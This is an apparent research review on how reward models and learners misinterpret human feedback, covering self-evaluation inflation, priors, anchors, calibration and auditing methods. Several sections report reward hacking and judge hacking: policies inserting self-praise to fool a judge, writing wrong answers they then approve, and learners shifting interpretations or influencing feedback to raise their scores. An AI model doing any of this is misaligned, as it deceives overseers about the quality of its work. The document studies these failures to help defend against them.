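An evaluator can settle on empty criteria even when no policy earns reward from it. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, encountered this problem when they trained a model to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution without the human labels such models normally learn from. They showed a language model about 13 solutions in a row, with a plus sign after each step before the first supposed mistake and a minus sign after the mistake. They then measured the probability the language model assigned to these signs, and trained the new model to propose the most probable ones.

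Each marked solution serves as an example for the next, so a repeated pattern becomes easy to predict. Two patterns scored spuriously well because they were regular, regardless of whether the marks were mathematically correct. One marked the first step as wrong in every solution, and the other found no mistakes anywhere. These convenient interpretations were selected for their fit, since there was no policy whose score could have influenced the training.

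Gadetsky and colleagues added a penalty that applies when these two patterns account for more than about 75% of a batch, weighted by solution length. They also rewarded the model for keeping its guesses spread out. With the weakest setting of this reward, the model reached the highest fit but became almost certain of its guesses by step 400. The researchers warn that it may have learned spurious patterns. They chose a stronger setting by watching the training curves.

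The finished model found mistakes better than the original language model when judging one solution at a time. On a combined score for solutions with and without mistakes, it reached 58.3 against the original's 49.8 on grade-school problems, and 39.8 against 26.6 on olympiad-level ones. The remedy worked partly because both bad patterns are easy to recognise. A similar penalty would not catch a model that had learned to trust confident wording unless someone had anticipated that pattern.

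When the researchers later trained policies with the finished model, one policy eventually learned to write a single sensible step and stop. This was ordinary reward hacking, because the criteria no longer changed.

### Models that judge their own answers

Scores become inflated when a model's own verdicts determine its reward. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained language models on school mathematics against their own judgements, with step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while only 20% were correct. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when made to commit to its own answer before judging.

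*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a delayed version of the same failure. A model that learned from its own evaluations became more accurate at first. Much later, its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that it would then approve. Including known answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

The pass rate can also rise without the judge becoming more lenient, because the policy may have found answers that the same judge accepts too easily. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict what software will display, and its policy learned to insert self-praise into the predictions, such as a remark that the operation had succeeded with every field correct. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives the example of a strong judge that accepted a fluent solution in which 5 + 8 + 28 came to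 31. In the paper's control experiment, a small policy's accuracy stayed flat when the reward came from the judge but rose by about five percentage points when it came from the correct answers. The judge's reward was therefore the problem, but nothing suggests that the judge's standards had changed.

The best test of whether reward causes leniency is in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025). They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to do a task and then grade their own answer. In one condition the grade was the reward, and in the other the reward came from an external measure of quality. Since the instructions were the same in both conditions, any extra grade inflation in the first comes from using the grade as the reward.

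On summarisation, the self-grade exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it was the reward, and by about 0.55 when it wasn't. The models were overconfident even without that reward, and the reward made this considerably worse. Part of the difference probably reflects poorer summaries rather than higher grades, because measured quality fell to about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in a run without self-grading. The inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, when the models classified film reviews as positive or negative. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make inflation more attractive, because an honest attempt is less likely to earn a high reward. If so, interpreting human feedback should be risky, since such feedback is often ambiguous.

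But the models in this experiment graded themselves, so they could earn the maximum by writing down a high number, without interpreting anyone else's feedback or revising any belief about an annotator's reliability, biases or knowledge. A learner with a feedback model would have to raise its score indirectly, through parameters that also have to explain the recorded votes, and this might limit the increase. The same design could test whether it does, by letting the policy's score adjust the feedback model in one run but not in another, with the same votes in both.

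## Which constraints stop convenient interpretations?

No single constraint stops every convenient interpretation. Normalisation and priors rule some out by assumption. Anchors, trusted validation data and separate calibration rule out more because they bring in outside information, but they are only as reliable as that information. If several interpretations remain, the learner can act cautiously under all of them, or people can correct how it reads their feedback.

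### Normalisation

Votes determine only the product of β and the rewards, so designers fix the size of one of them by convention, for example by giving the rewards an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes the ambiguity about scale but not about sign, because the reversed rewards also satisfy the convention.

In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine several expert models, each trained to do well on one measure of quality, and infer from a person's choices how much weight that person gives each measure. The weights are normalised to add up to 1, which fixes the scale, and they can't be negative, which fixes the sign. Ruling out negative weights is an assumption about people, because someone who dislikes a quality can get a weight of zero for it but nothing lower.

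Normalisation can also discard information. Shen and colleagues divide the differences between two outputs by the largest difference, so a pair that differs by 0.01 on one measure and 0.005 on another counts the same as a pair that differs by 2 and 1. A similar loss occurs if the learner has a separate reward function for each person. In the earlier example, Ana usually picked A and Ben usually picked B. If a designer gave each person's favourite a reward of 1 and the other answer 0, the two answers' totals would tie however strongly Ana or Ben felt.

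A convention of this kind fixes only one number, so it does little to constrain a learner that has a separate β for every comparison and can still adjust thousands of other numbers.

### Priors and shrinkage

A prior makes extreme weights improbable before the learner sees any votes. Suppose a designer puts a Beta(10, 2) prior on each annotator's quality, which is the probability that the annotator agrees with the true preference. This prior works like 12 imaginary earlier votes, 10 of which were right. Its mean is 0.83, and it gives only a 0.6% probability to a quality below one half.

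If an annotator agrees with the current reward on one of five votes, the raw estimate of their quality is 0.2, and the learner would start reversing their votes. With the prior, the estimate is (10 + 1) / (12 + 5) = 0.65, so the learner still counts their votes as weak evidence. But the prior doesn't prevent reversal if the disagreement persists. If the annotator agrees on 20 of 100 votes, the estimate falls to 30 / 112 = 0.27, and the learner reverses their votes.

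It also favors the reward that most annotators prefer. In the earlier example of five annotators, three preferred flattery and two preferred accuracy, and the votes fitted either reward equally well. If flattery is the true reward, three annotators have a quality of 0.8 and two have 0.2. If accuracy is the true reward, three have 0.2 and two have 0.8. Beta(10, 2) makes a quality of 0.8 about 65,000 times as probable as one of 0.2, so the learner becomes almost certain that flattery is the true reward.

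For single comparisons, a designer can put a price on exceptions. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat bad labels as rare outliers. Each vote gets a correction δ, and the learner pays a penalty of λ × |δ| for using it:

P(recorded vote) = σ(r(winner) − r(loser) + δ)

At the best fit, δ stays at zero unless the reward gives the recorded vote a probability below 1 − λ, in which case it raises the probability to exactly that level. With λ = 0.6, δ raises a vote's probability from 10% to 40%, which reduces the vote's pull on the reward from 0.9 to 0.6. The correction can't reverse a vote, so it is safer than a weight that can fall below one half, even to zero. But it reduces the pull of a misclick and a sincere minority view in the same way.

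*Shrinkage* pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, and pulls hardest when the person has given little feedback. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies it to people who rate answers from 0 to 100. Some of them use the whole scale and others stay near the top. Raj trains one reward model on everyone's votes, freezes it, and then fits a slope aₖ and an offset bₖ for each person k:

rating = aₖ × reward + bₖ + error

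The final slope mixes the person's own fitted slope with the average one:

final slope = ω × own slope + (1 − ω) × average slope, where ω = D / (D + V)

D measures how much true slopes differ between people, and V measures how uncertain a person's slope is. Suppose the average slope is 10, D is 4, and someone's ratings suggest a slope of −2, as if they preferred answers the reward model scores lower. If they have rated only a few answers, V might be 12. Then ω is 0.25 and the final slope is 7. If they have rated many, V might be 1, which gives an ω of 0.8 and a final slope of 0.4. With even more ratings, the final slope could fall below zero, as it did for one person out of 1,394 in the PRISM data.

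Raj compared four ways of predicting ratings that the fit had not used:

| Method | Typical error, in rating points |
|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 27.13 |
| One slope and offset for everybody | 25.52 |
| A slope and offset for each person, no shrinkage | 23.73 |
| A slope and offset for each person, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.58% on PRISM and by 9.66% on PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, compared with using a single slope and offset for everyone. Most of the improvement on PRISM came from fitting each person separately, which reduced the error by 7.02% even without shrinkage. But predictions got worse for two of three models in the Llama family when the reward model had learned to rate coherence.

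A better fit to ratings is also not evidence of a better reward. Most of the improvement in fit remained when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information, because knowing that someone rates generously helps predict their ratings whatever the reward is. The share of pairs ranked correctly was 68.34% with or without the personal slopes, because a positive slope and an offset never change which of two answers scores higher. If the reward model has learned to give flattering answers higher scores, PEBS will predict people's ratings more accurately but still rank those answers higher.

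Priors can make a learner's outputs worse even when nobody's feedback is reversed. With 100 choices from each simulated person, Shen and colleagues' personalised models beat an equal mix of the experts in 91.7% of decided comparisons on radiology summaries, 77.1% on image captions and 64.3% on stories. Their priors kept the inferred weights steadier from one sample of choices to the next, but a version without priors often produced outputs that the simulated people liked more. If the outputs a person compares never differ in some quality, even a large number of choices contains no direct information about how much that person values it, so the learner's estimate comes mostly from the prior.

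The learner's starting point can act as a weak prior, as the near-optimal start did for Shah and colleagues, but nothing keeps the learner near it as training continues.

### Anchors

An anchor supplies a fact that votes can't. Fang and colleagues show exactly what two anchors contribute in a reward model that learns how much opinions of each answer vary. In their model, an answer has an average reward r and its own noise level s, and people compare random draws from the two answers' distributions:

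P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the reward gap is 1 and both noise levels are 1, people prefer A 76% of the time. The percentage is the same if the gap and both noise levels are 2, or if both rewards are 100 points higher. Comparisons therefore can't determine the absolute level of the rewards, or distinguish a large gap with a lot of noise from a small gap with little noise.

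The anchors are two yes-or-no labels on a single answer. One label records whether the answer is better than a low threshold t₁, and the other whether it is better than a high threshold t₂. If a share q₁ of judgements puts the answer above t₁ and a share q₂ puts it above t₂, then with z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂),

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. An answer that clears the low one 69% of the time and the high one 31% of the time has a reward of 0.5 and a noise level of about 1. If it clears them 60% and 40% of the time, the reward is still 0.5 but the noise level is about 2. The two percentages give two equations for two unknowns, the reward and the noise level, so the solution is unique. In practice nobody has hundreds of judgements of one answer, so the network has to pool labels from similar answers.

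Fang and colleagues tested the method on data where annotators had disagreed. The table shows how often reward models built on a small Llama model ranked the better answer first. RewardBench is a standard test for reward models, and PPE-P measures agreement with human votes. The anchors in the last column came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model used as a judge.

| Training data | Test | Bradley–Terry | Learned noise, no anchors | Learned noise, two anchors |
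|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |

Without anchors, learning the noise level did not consistently help, and the estimated rewards and noise levels remained strongly correlated. Anchors weakened that correlation and raised accuracy a good deal on RewardBench, though hardly at all on human votes. With half the anchors, the method still beat nearly all the alternatives on RewardBench. A chatbot trained on the rewards learned without anchors soon began to exploit its reward model, while one trained on the rewards learned with anchors stayed stable.

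Some of this improvement may come from copying stronger models rather than from identifiability. The anchor labels came from strong outside models, either a language model or an existing reward model, and the methods without anchors didn't have this information. The experiments also don't test biased anchors. If the outside model favors flattering answers, its labels will identify a unique reward that favors them too.

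Anchors from other sources have different weaknesses. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a language model graded answers as good, normal or bad. The researchers then checked mathematics and coding answers against known solutions and downgraded the incorrect ones to bad. Labels based on these checks don't depend on anyone's taste, but they exist only for questions with checkable answers.

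*E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) scores the emotions in videos using anchors built from careful human ratings. Fifteen volunteers rated 400 videos, and the researchers kept the 383 on which the ratings agreed well. They held those scores fixed while using comparisons to place 2,141 other videos on the same scale, and they reserved 30% of the comparisons for matching a video against an anchor with a similar score. This takes considerable work, and choosing anchors by consensus drops the videos that divide people. That is reasonable for a benchmark of typical emotional reactions, but a learner calibrated this way would have little data on real disagreement.

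Anchors can also determine the sign, provided they test for the relevant bias. In the earlier example, a few questions whose flattering answer the designer knows to be false would expose the three annotators who prefer flattery. A hundred sums with no flattery in either answer would not, because all five annotators would look reliable on them.

### Trusted validation data

A learner that trusts annotators for agreeing with its current reward can confirm its own mistakes. A designer can break the loop by setting the weights according to performance on separate, trusted votes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, learn weights for preference data in this way:

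choose weights w to minimise the loss of r_w on the validation votes, where r_w is the reward that best fits the training votes weighted by w

This is called bilevel optimisation because each candidate set of weights requires its own fit. In practice, a training vote gains weight if moving the reward towards it also improves predictions of the validation votes. How often an annotator agrees with the other annotators no longer matters.

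This works only if the validation votes are better than the training votes. If most annotators prefer flattery and the designer sets aside a random tenth of all the votes for validation, most of those votes will favor flattery too, and the reward learner will give careful annotators less weight for the same reason as before.

With this method, whoever picks the validation set chooses the interpretation. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) makes that choice explicit by using several validation sets, each of which checks the reward model against a different objective, and letting the designer set how much each objective matters. Prioritizing some objectives led to learned weights on the training datasets that lowered validation loss for those objectives. These weights apply to whole datasets and are always positive, so the learner can reduce a dataset's influence but can't reverse it.

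Studies of *influence functions* suggest how much trusted data can achieve. An influence function estimates how the loss on the validation votes would change if one training comparison were removed. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used these estimates to flag 100 suspicious comparisons, and human annotators judged 47 of them to be mislabelled. Such a list is useful for a person to check, but a learner that automatically discounted all 100 would have discounted 53 labels that the annotators did not consider wrong. The benefit to the reward model may also be small. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) removed the most harmful tenth of a set of comparisons of summaries, and accuracy rose by 1.5%.

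### Calibrating first, then freezing

Designers can fit the feedback model separately from the reward. They estimate it on questions with known answers, freeze it, and then fit the reward to ordinary feedback. Ghosal and colleagues measured β this way. When an ordinary vote doesn't match the learner's predictions, the learner has to revise the reward, because its estimate of the annotator's reliability is fixed.

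Freezing the parameters that define the score also blocks self-serving interpretations, as long as it happens before the policy earns any reward and the policy had no influence on the calibration. The score then cannot influence those parameters. The counterfactual remedy of Armstrong and colleagues prevents the same influence for a learner that must keep learning.

Calibrating a separate β well for every annotator takes a lot of data. Suppose an annotator answers 40 calibration questions, each with a known reward gap of one point, and picks the better answer 32 times. The estimate of β is log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.2. Shrinking each estimate towards the group average would help, and it is less risky here than in a joint fit because the correct answers are known.

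The method fails if people answer the calibration questions differently from the real ones. An annotator who recognises the calibration questions might pick the better answer 95% of the time, then hurry through the real work and pick it only 65% of the time. The frozen β would be 2.94 instead of 0.62, so the learner would treat each hurried vote as 95% reliable. Designers can reduce this problem by mixing calibration questions into the ordinary work and making them look the same.

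Questions with known answers are hard to make representative because they tend to be factual, and a preference for flattery may not show up on them. The frozen model of human feedback would then omit that preference, with the same result as any fixed model that leaves out a bias.

People also change. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) simulated a person still learning a task in a grid world, and an observer who assumed the person's behaviour followed a fixed rule. The observer ended up giving the true reward a probability barely above 4%. An observer who allowed for learning, but was somewhat wrong about how the person learned, did much better. For one type of learner, it gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% across a wide range of wrong settings. A frozen model may therefore be good enough for annotators who improve with practice if it includes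 that improvement, even if it gets some details wrong. The alternative is to recalibrate from time to time, using only the calibration questions to update the model.

### Acting well under every interpretation that still fits

Sometimes these constraints leave several interpretations standing. The learner can then avoid choosing between them, and look for an action that is acceptable under all of them. Suppose a chatbot can't tell whether annotators wanted accuracy or a confident tone. It considers three responses to a difficult question:

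| Response | Reward if people want accuracy | Reward if people want confidence | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident guess | −4 | 3 | −4 |
| Careful answer | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the chatbot gives the confidence interpretation a probability of 80%, the guess has an expected reward of 1.6 and the careful answer 1.2, so a chatbot that maximises expected reward will guess. A chatbot that maximises its worst-case reward will give the careful answer. It loses a little reward if people wanted confidence, but avoids a serious mistake if they didn't. This makes the convenient interpretation much less harmful, even if nobody can prove it false.

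The same rule becomes useless if the set of interpretations is too large. Suppose the votes also fit an interpretation in which annotators reversed their preference for accuracy. The guess is then worth 4 and the careful answer −2, so the careful answer's worst case falls below zero and the chatbot gives no answer. If a reward and its exact opposite both remain in the set, no action can have a worst case above zero. Lazzati and Metelli's rule from earlier compares each action with the best one available, so inaction counts as a loss. It still leads to silence here, because the largest possible loss is 4 for silence and 6 for either of the other responses.

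A designer therefore has to rule out absurd interpretations before making the learner account for the rest. One way is to use probabilities. Shen and colleagues' method estimates a probability distribution over a person's weights, and in simulations its 90% intervals contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 choices and 89.2% after 25. But the simulated people followed the method's own assumptions, and the intervals can be badly wrong for people who don't.

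A milder form of caution subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Fang and colleagues scored answers by a low quantile of their reward distribution. At the 10% quantile, the score is r − 1.28 × s, where r is the average reward and s is the noise level. An answer with r = 2 and s = 1.5 scores 0.08, while one with r = 1.5 and s = 0.5 scores 0.86. Choosing among several answers by this score gave better results than choosing by average reward, according to a separate reward model. But s measures how much opinions of an answer vary, not whether the learner has understood those opinions. If annotators all love flattery, flattering answers will get little penalty, while answers that a minority values and others dislike will get a large one.

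Caution also doesn't remove the learner's incentive to change the set of interpretations it considers. Suppose it can score 0.4 under a strict interpretation and 0.9 under a lenient one, so its worst case is 0.4. If it can get people to give feedback that rules out the strict interpretation, its worst case rises to 0.9. A cautious learner therefore needs the same safeguards against influencing its feedback as any other learner.

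### Letting people correct the interpretation

Every constraint so far relies on something the learner can't question, such as a prior, a judge or a set of calibration answers. If that is wrong, the learner can't find out. *Learning Normativity*, by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, proposes a learner that treats no feedback and no loss function as perfect. Demski compares this to how children learn a language. Children hear mistakes, including from their teachers, dictionaries contain spelling errors, and nobody can state all the rules. Nearly everyone still learns to speak well, and some people end up speaking better than their teachers.

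Demski wants feedback to be *reinterpretable*, so that later lessons can change how the learner interprets earlier feedback. People should also be able to comment on the learner's reasoning and not only its actions. For example, annotators might tell a chatbot that they chose long answers because these were more complete, not because they were long. The chatbot should then use that explanation to reinterpret all the earlier votes.

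Comments of this kind could exclude interpretations that no number of votes would refute. Demski's example is a model that defines people's values as whatever their feedback indicates. This model predicts feedback very well, even from people the system has manipulated, so a learner that selects models for predictive accuracy will keep it. People could reject it directly, because they know others can mislead them.

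A correction is also feedback, so the learner needs a rule for interpreting it. That rule may be wrong too, and correcting it requires yet another rule. Demski accepts that each step gains something but leaves a new problem one level up. He proposes that the learner share what it learns across levels, so that people don't have to give separate feedback on each one. For instance, preferring simple explanations is a sensible starting rule at every level, though not a sufficient one. If the learner discovers that annotators overstate their confidence when they rate answers, it could also allow for this habit when they correct its interpretation.

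Standard Bayesian learning doesn't carry lessons from one interpretation to another in this way. Suppose a learner assigns 40% probability to the true interpretation and 30% to each of two convenient ones. One is that annotators who object to flattery are careless about medicine, and the other is that they are careless about law. If people rule out the first, the learner rescales the remaining probabilities, and the second rises from 30% to 43%. A person would instead become more suspicious of the second, because it makes the same kind of mistake. Demski points out this flaw and concludes that the learner needs an explicit model of what makes an interpretation bad.

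Nobody has yet built such a learner. Demski's first attempt uses *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the best few per cent of a set of fairly safe options instead of taking the very best. In his design, quantilizers choose the goals and safe options of further quantilizers until another round makes no difference. He acknowledges that the design falls short on the feature that matters most here, because the way it translates feedback into an update is "fixed forever".

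The proposal also gives the learner more room for convenient interpretations. Demski acknowledges that a system that judges its own interpretations could reinterpret feedback in harmful ways. He hopes that a good enough starting point would lead it towards better interpretations, but no experiment supports this yet. One reader doubted that people can give good feedback about reasoning at ever higher levels, and suggested that treating feedback as uncertain, as Boltzmann rationality does, might be enough. The doubt is serious, but the suggestion seems too optimistic where people share a bias, since the model would treat the bias as a preference.

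Designers can use a modest version of the idea without solving the regress. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends looking for questions that annotators answer inconsistently and criteria that they understand differently, then rewriting the questions or instructions and asking again. This requires another round of annotation, but people, not the learner, decide what went wrong, and they replace the old votes with new ones instead of reinterpreting them.

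### Matching constraints to failures

| Constraint | What it blocks | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Arbitrary overall scale | Reversed signs, a separate β for each comparison | Loses information about strength of preference |
| Priors and shrinkage | Extreme weights based on little data | Biases that most annotators share | Discounts people who really are unusual |
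| Anchors | Ambiguous scale and noise, and reversed signs if the anchors test for them | Biases in the anchors or outside their coverage | Labels from experts or a trusted judge |
| Trusted validation data | Weights that depend on agreement with the current reward | Biases in the validation votes | A second, better set of votes |
| Calibrating, then freezing | Blaming annotators for surprising votes, and changing φ to earn reward | Behaviour that differs from the calibration | Known answers, repeated as people change |
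| Acting well under every interpretation | Serious harm from choosing the wrong one | True interpretations missing from the set, and influence over the set | Inaction when the set is too large |
| Feedback about interpretation | Wrong interpretations that predict votes well | Misreading of the corrections themselves | People's time, and a learner that nobody has built |

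## How could an audit detect a convenient interpretation?

An auditor can refit the learner under other interpretations to see which conclusions change, and check the learned weights against evidence that the fit didn't use. These tests can show that the data don't support an interpretation, or that it conflicts with how annotators behave. They can't prove an interpretation true, because each test relies on some assumption about people.

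### Why good predictions are not enough

Developers usually check a reward model by holding back some votes from training and counting how many it predicts correctly. This check can't distinguish between interpretations that predict the same votes. Even when the predictions differ, the interpretation that predicts more votes correctly may produce a worse reward, as happened in Shah and colleagues' maze experiments.

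Accuracy can also stay high while the reward deteriorates. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on chatbot comparisons with up to half the labels reversed. Reversing 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. For the smaller of two models, reversing about 16% halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of this gap because it depends only on which answer scores higher.

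Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A model trained with half the labels reversed did no better than random choice, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the scores it gave its picks rose steadily as it got more answers to choose from.

Held-out votes may also cover the wrong questions. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) measured the accuracy of reward models on RewardBench2, a public test set, and then used those reward models to train three small language models. Higher accuracy on RewardBench2 tended to go with worse policies. Accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy predicted policy quality better, so an auditor should test on the kind of prompts the policy will face.

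### Refit from many starting points

The auditor repeats the joint fit with different random seeds, starting weights and learning rates, then compares the rewards. Comparing only the likelihoods would miss the problem, which arises when fits predict the votes equally well but rank answers differently.

The comparison should use reward gaps or rankings, not raw scores, because votes determine only differences in reward. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten identically configured reward models on the same votes. The models gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman, though some of that spread may only reflect different zero points.

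Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models with a small penalty that keeps the two rewards in each pair close to a sum of zero. They pretrained a language model five times with different seeds and turned each copy into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The reward models had almost identical accuracy on held-out votes, averaging 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points for medium-sized models that judged summaries. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. An auditor who finds this much disagreement can conclude that the votes leave much of the reward undetermined.

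Varying only the seed is too narrow a test, because the base model can also affect what a reward model learns. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical votes, starting from either Llama or Gemma, two families of language models. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama version ranked words about individual achievement relatively high, while the Gemma version did the same for words about relationships. Bringing the two close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and in an exploratory test with a third family, Qwen, that many did not close the gap. None of these models learned annotator weights. If the weights were fitted jointly with the reward, the base model's leanings could presumably affect them too, since the learner would begin by giving more weight to annotators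 who share those leanings.

An audit should include some refits from starting points that ordinary training would never reach, such as reversed rewards. Luo and colleagues' method always starts near the reward that most votes support, so a hundred refits with new seeds would probably all give the reward the same sign, even though the reversed reward fits equally well if every weight w becomes 1 − w. If a refit from reversed rewards reaches an equally high likelihood, the auditor knows that the starting point or the penalty on low weights determined the sign, not the votes.

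Agreement between refits doesn't show that the reward is right, because they can all share the same error. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Training for quality still made summaries too long, and training for factual accuracy still made them too short. If most annotators like flattery, every refit may reward it.

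### Hold the feedback parameters at other values

Refits find only the interpretations that training happens to reach. An auditor can search further by fixing one feedback parameter at a series of values and refitting everything else each time. Plotting the best log-likelihood at each value gives a curve called a *profile likelihood*. In a well-behaved model with plenty of data, the values whose best log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum form a 95% interval. The auditor then records which decisions change within that interval.

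Suppose long answers beat short ones in 70% of votes, and correct answers beat wrong ones of the same length in 90%. The auditor sets the annotators' shared bias towards long answers at three values:

| Bias towards long answers | Reward of long minus short | Reward of correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 2.20 |
| 1 | −0.15 | 2.20 |

All three rows predict the same votes. The preference for correct answers holds in every row, but whether the chatbot should write longer answers depends on a number that the votes don't determine. If the trained chatbot has become more long-winded, the auditor can tell the developer that the feedback didn't determine whether it should.

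An auditor can also use Lazzati and Metelli's framework to measure how much the choice of reward could affect a comparison between a new chatbot and an old one. The auditor finds the largest and smallest advantage that any reward that fits the feedback well gives the new chatbot. If these are 0.6 and −0.2, the safest single estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.4. Since the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't establish that the new chatbot is better.

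This test covers only parameters that the feedback model contains. If the model has no term for flattery, changing its other parameters will not reveal a bias towards it. Changing one parameter at a time can also miss decisions that depend on two together. Each value tested requires another training run, and the 1.92 rule may not hold for a large neural network. A rougher rule is to accept any value whose loss on held-out votes falls within the normal variation between random seeds.

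### Plant items and annotators

Planted items are anchors that the auditor mixes into ordinary annotation work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends using a few tens to a hundred of them, whose answers are known for certain and whose format matches the other items. In its experiment with 90 annotators, success on such items was a better sign that someone had done the rest of the work well than success on obvious checks that told people which option to select.

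The paper finds items with certain answers by taking the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident. On most of six datasets, that model agreed with the human label on over 90% of the tenth of comparisons it was most confident about. An auditor shouldn't use the reward model under audit for this, because annotators would then pass by agreeing with it. Questions whose answers can be checked independently avoid this problem.

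The auditor can also add fake annotators to the data, for example by copying a real annotator's votes and reversing a known share of them. In a model with signed weights, a copy with a random half of its votes reversed should get a weight near zero, and a copy with every vote reversed should get the negative of the original's weight.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) reports a similar check on single comparisons. It reversed 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels in two datasets and compared the average learned weights of reversed and unaltered labels. The weights distinguished the two groups, but less clearly as more labels were reversed.

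Random reversals are an easy test, though. Wu found that reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Simulated annotators should therefore include some who err on close calls and some who share a bias, such as always choosing the flattering answer. If the learner gives the biased annotators more weight than the careful ones, it is confirming its own error. But a simulation can reveal only the kinds of mistake the auditor thought to include.

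### A low weight and 45 correct answers

Suppose the learner gives an annotator a weight of 0.3, and this annotator answers 45 of 50 planted items correctly. The annotator's observed accuracy is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 96%.

Whether this contradicts the weight depends on the formula. Under REALM's formula, an annotator with a weight of 0.3 would be right at most 65% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 / 2) when there are two options, and would get 45 or more out of 50 right about once in 20,000 attempts. The label "unreliable" is therefore wrong for items like these. If a reliable annotator would get every planted item right, the score implies a weight of about 0.8, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.91.

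If 0.3 is a rationality parameter β, the conflict is less clear. An annotator with this β picks the better of two answers only 57% of the time when it is one point better, but 90% of the time when it is 7.3 points better. Planted items have obvious answers, so their reward gaps might be that large. The auditor should calculate the score that the learner's rewards and β predict on these 50 items and compare it with the actual score of 45.

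The score doesn't prove in either case that the annotator is reliable on contested comparisons. The auditor chose the planted items because their answers are certain, so these items mainly test attention and basic knowledge. Someone could get 90% of them right and still pick the flattering answer whenever the facts don't settle which answer is better. We would also expect the same score from a careful person with an unusual but sincere view, whose weight fell because the learner treats disagreement as error.

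The auditor can check which votes lowered this annotator's weight. If most of them concern one subject, such as politics, the single weight probably combines good work on other subjects with disagreement on this one. Asking the annotator some of those questions again would show whether the disagreement is stable. The auditor can also refit the reward with this annotator's weight set to 0.8. If no decision changes, the wrong weight did little harm.

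### Compare groups of annotators

Small errors in individual weights can add up to a large loss of influence for a group. To check for this, the auditor compares each group's average weight with its error rate on planted items. Disagreement with the learned reward can't serve as the error rate, because the learner already used that disagreement to set the weights.

The warning sign is that the learner gives two groups of annotators different weights even though their error rates are similar. If the groups' weights average 0.8 and 0.4 but both get 90% of planted items right, carelessness doesn't explain the difference, and the learner may be discounting a minority view. With 30 annotators per group, each answering 20 planted items, the auditor would usually detect a five-percentage-point difference in accuracy if the answers are independent.

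The result depends on how the auditor groups the annotators. Comparing them by age, gender and nationality won't reveal a taste shared across those categories, so grouping annotators who tend to vote alike is also worthwhile. Equal scores on planted items show only that two groups are similarly attentive on easy questions, not that both are free of bias.

### Watch the interpretation during repeated training

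If the feedback model keeps changing while the policy trains, the auditor should check whether the policy gains from the changes. At each update, the auditor scores the same sample of the policy's answers under the old and new interpretations, so any difference comes from the interpretation. The auditor measures every score against a fixed set of reference answers so that a change of zero point or scale doesn't look like a gain.

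Suppose a set of answers scores 0.40 before the learner updates its model of human feedback, and the same answers score 0.60 afterward. Further training then produces new answers that score 0.65. Reinterpreting the feedback raised the score by 0.20, while changing the answers raised it by only 0.05.

A rise in the policy's score after the learner changes its interpretation of feedback could be legitimate, since the old interpretation may have been wrong and scored the policy too low. To check, the auditor collects new votes on comparisons where the two interpretations make different predictions, from people whom neither the learner nor the policy has influenced. If the new interpretation doesn't predict these votes better than the old one, the votes don't support the higher score. One unsupported gain could be chance, but a series of them would suggest that the learner is choosing interpretations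 because they raise the score.

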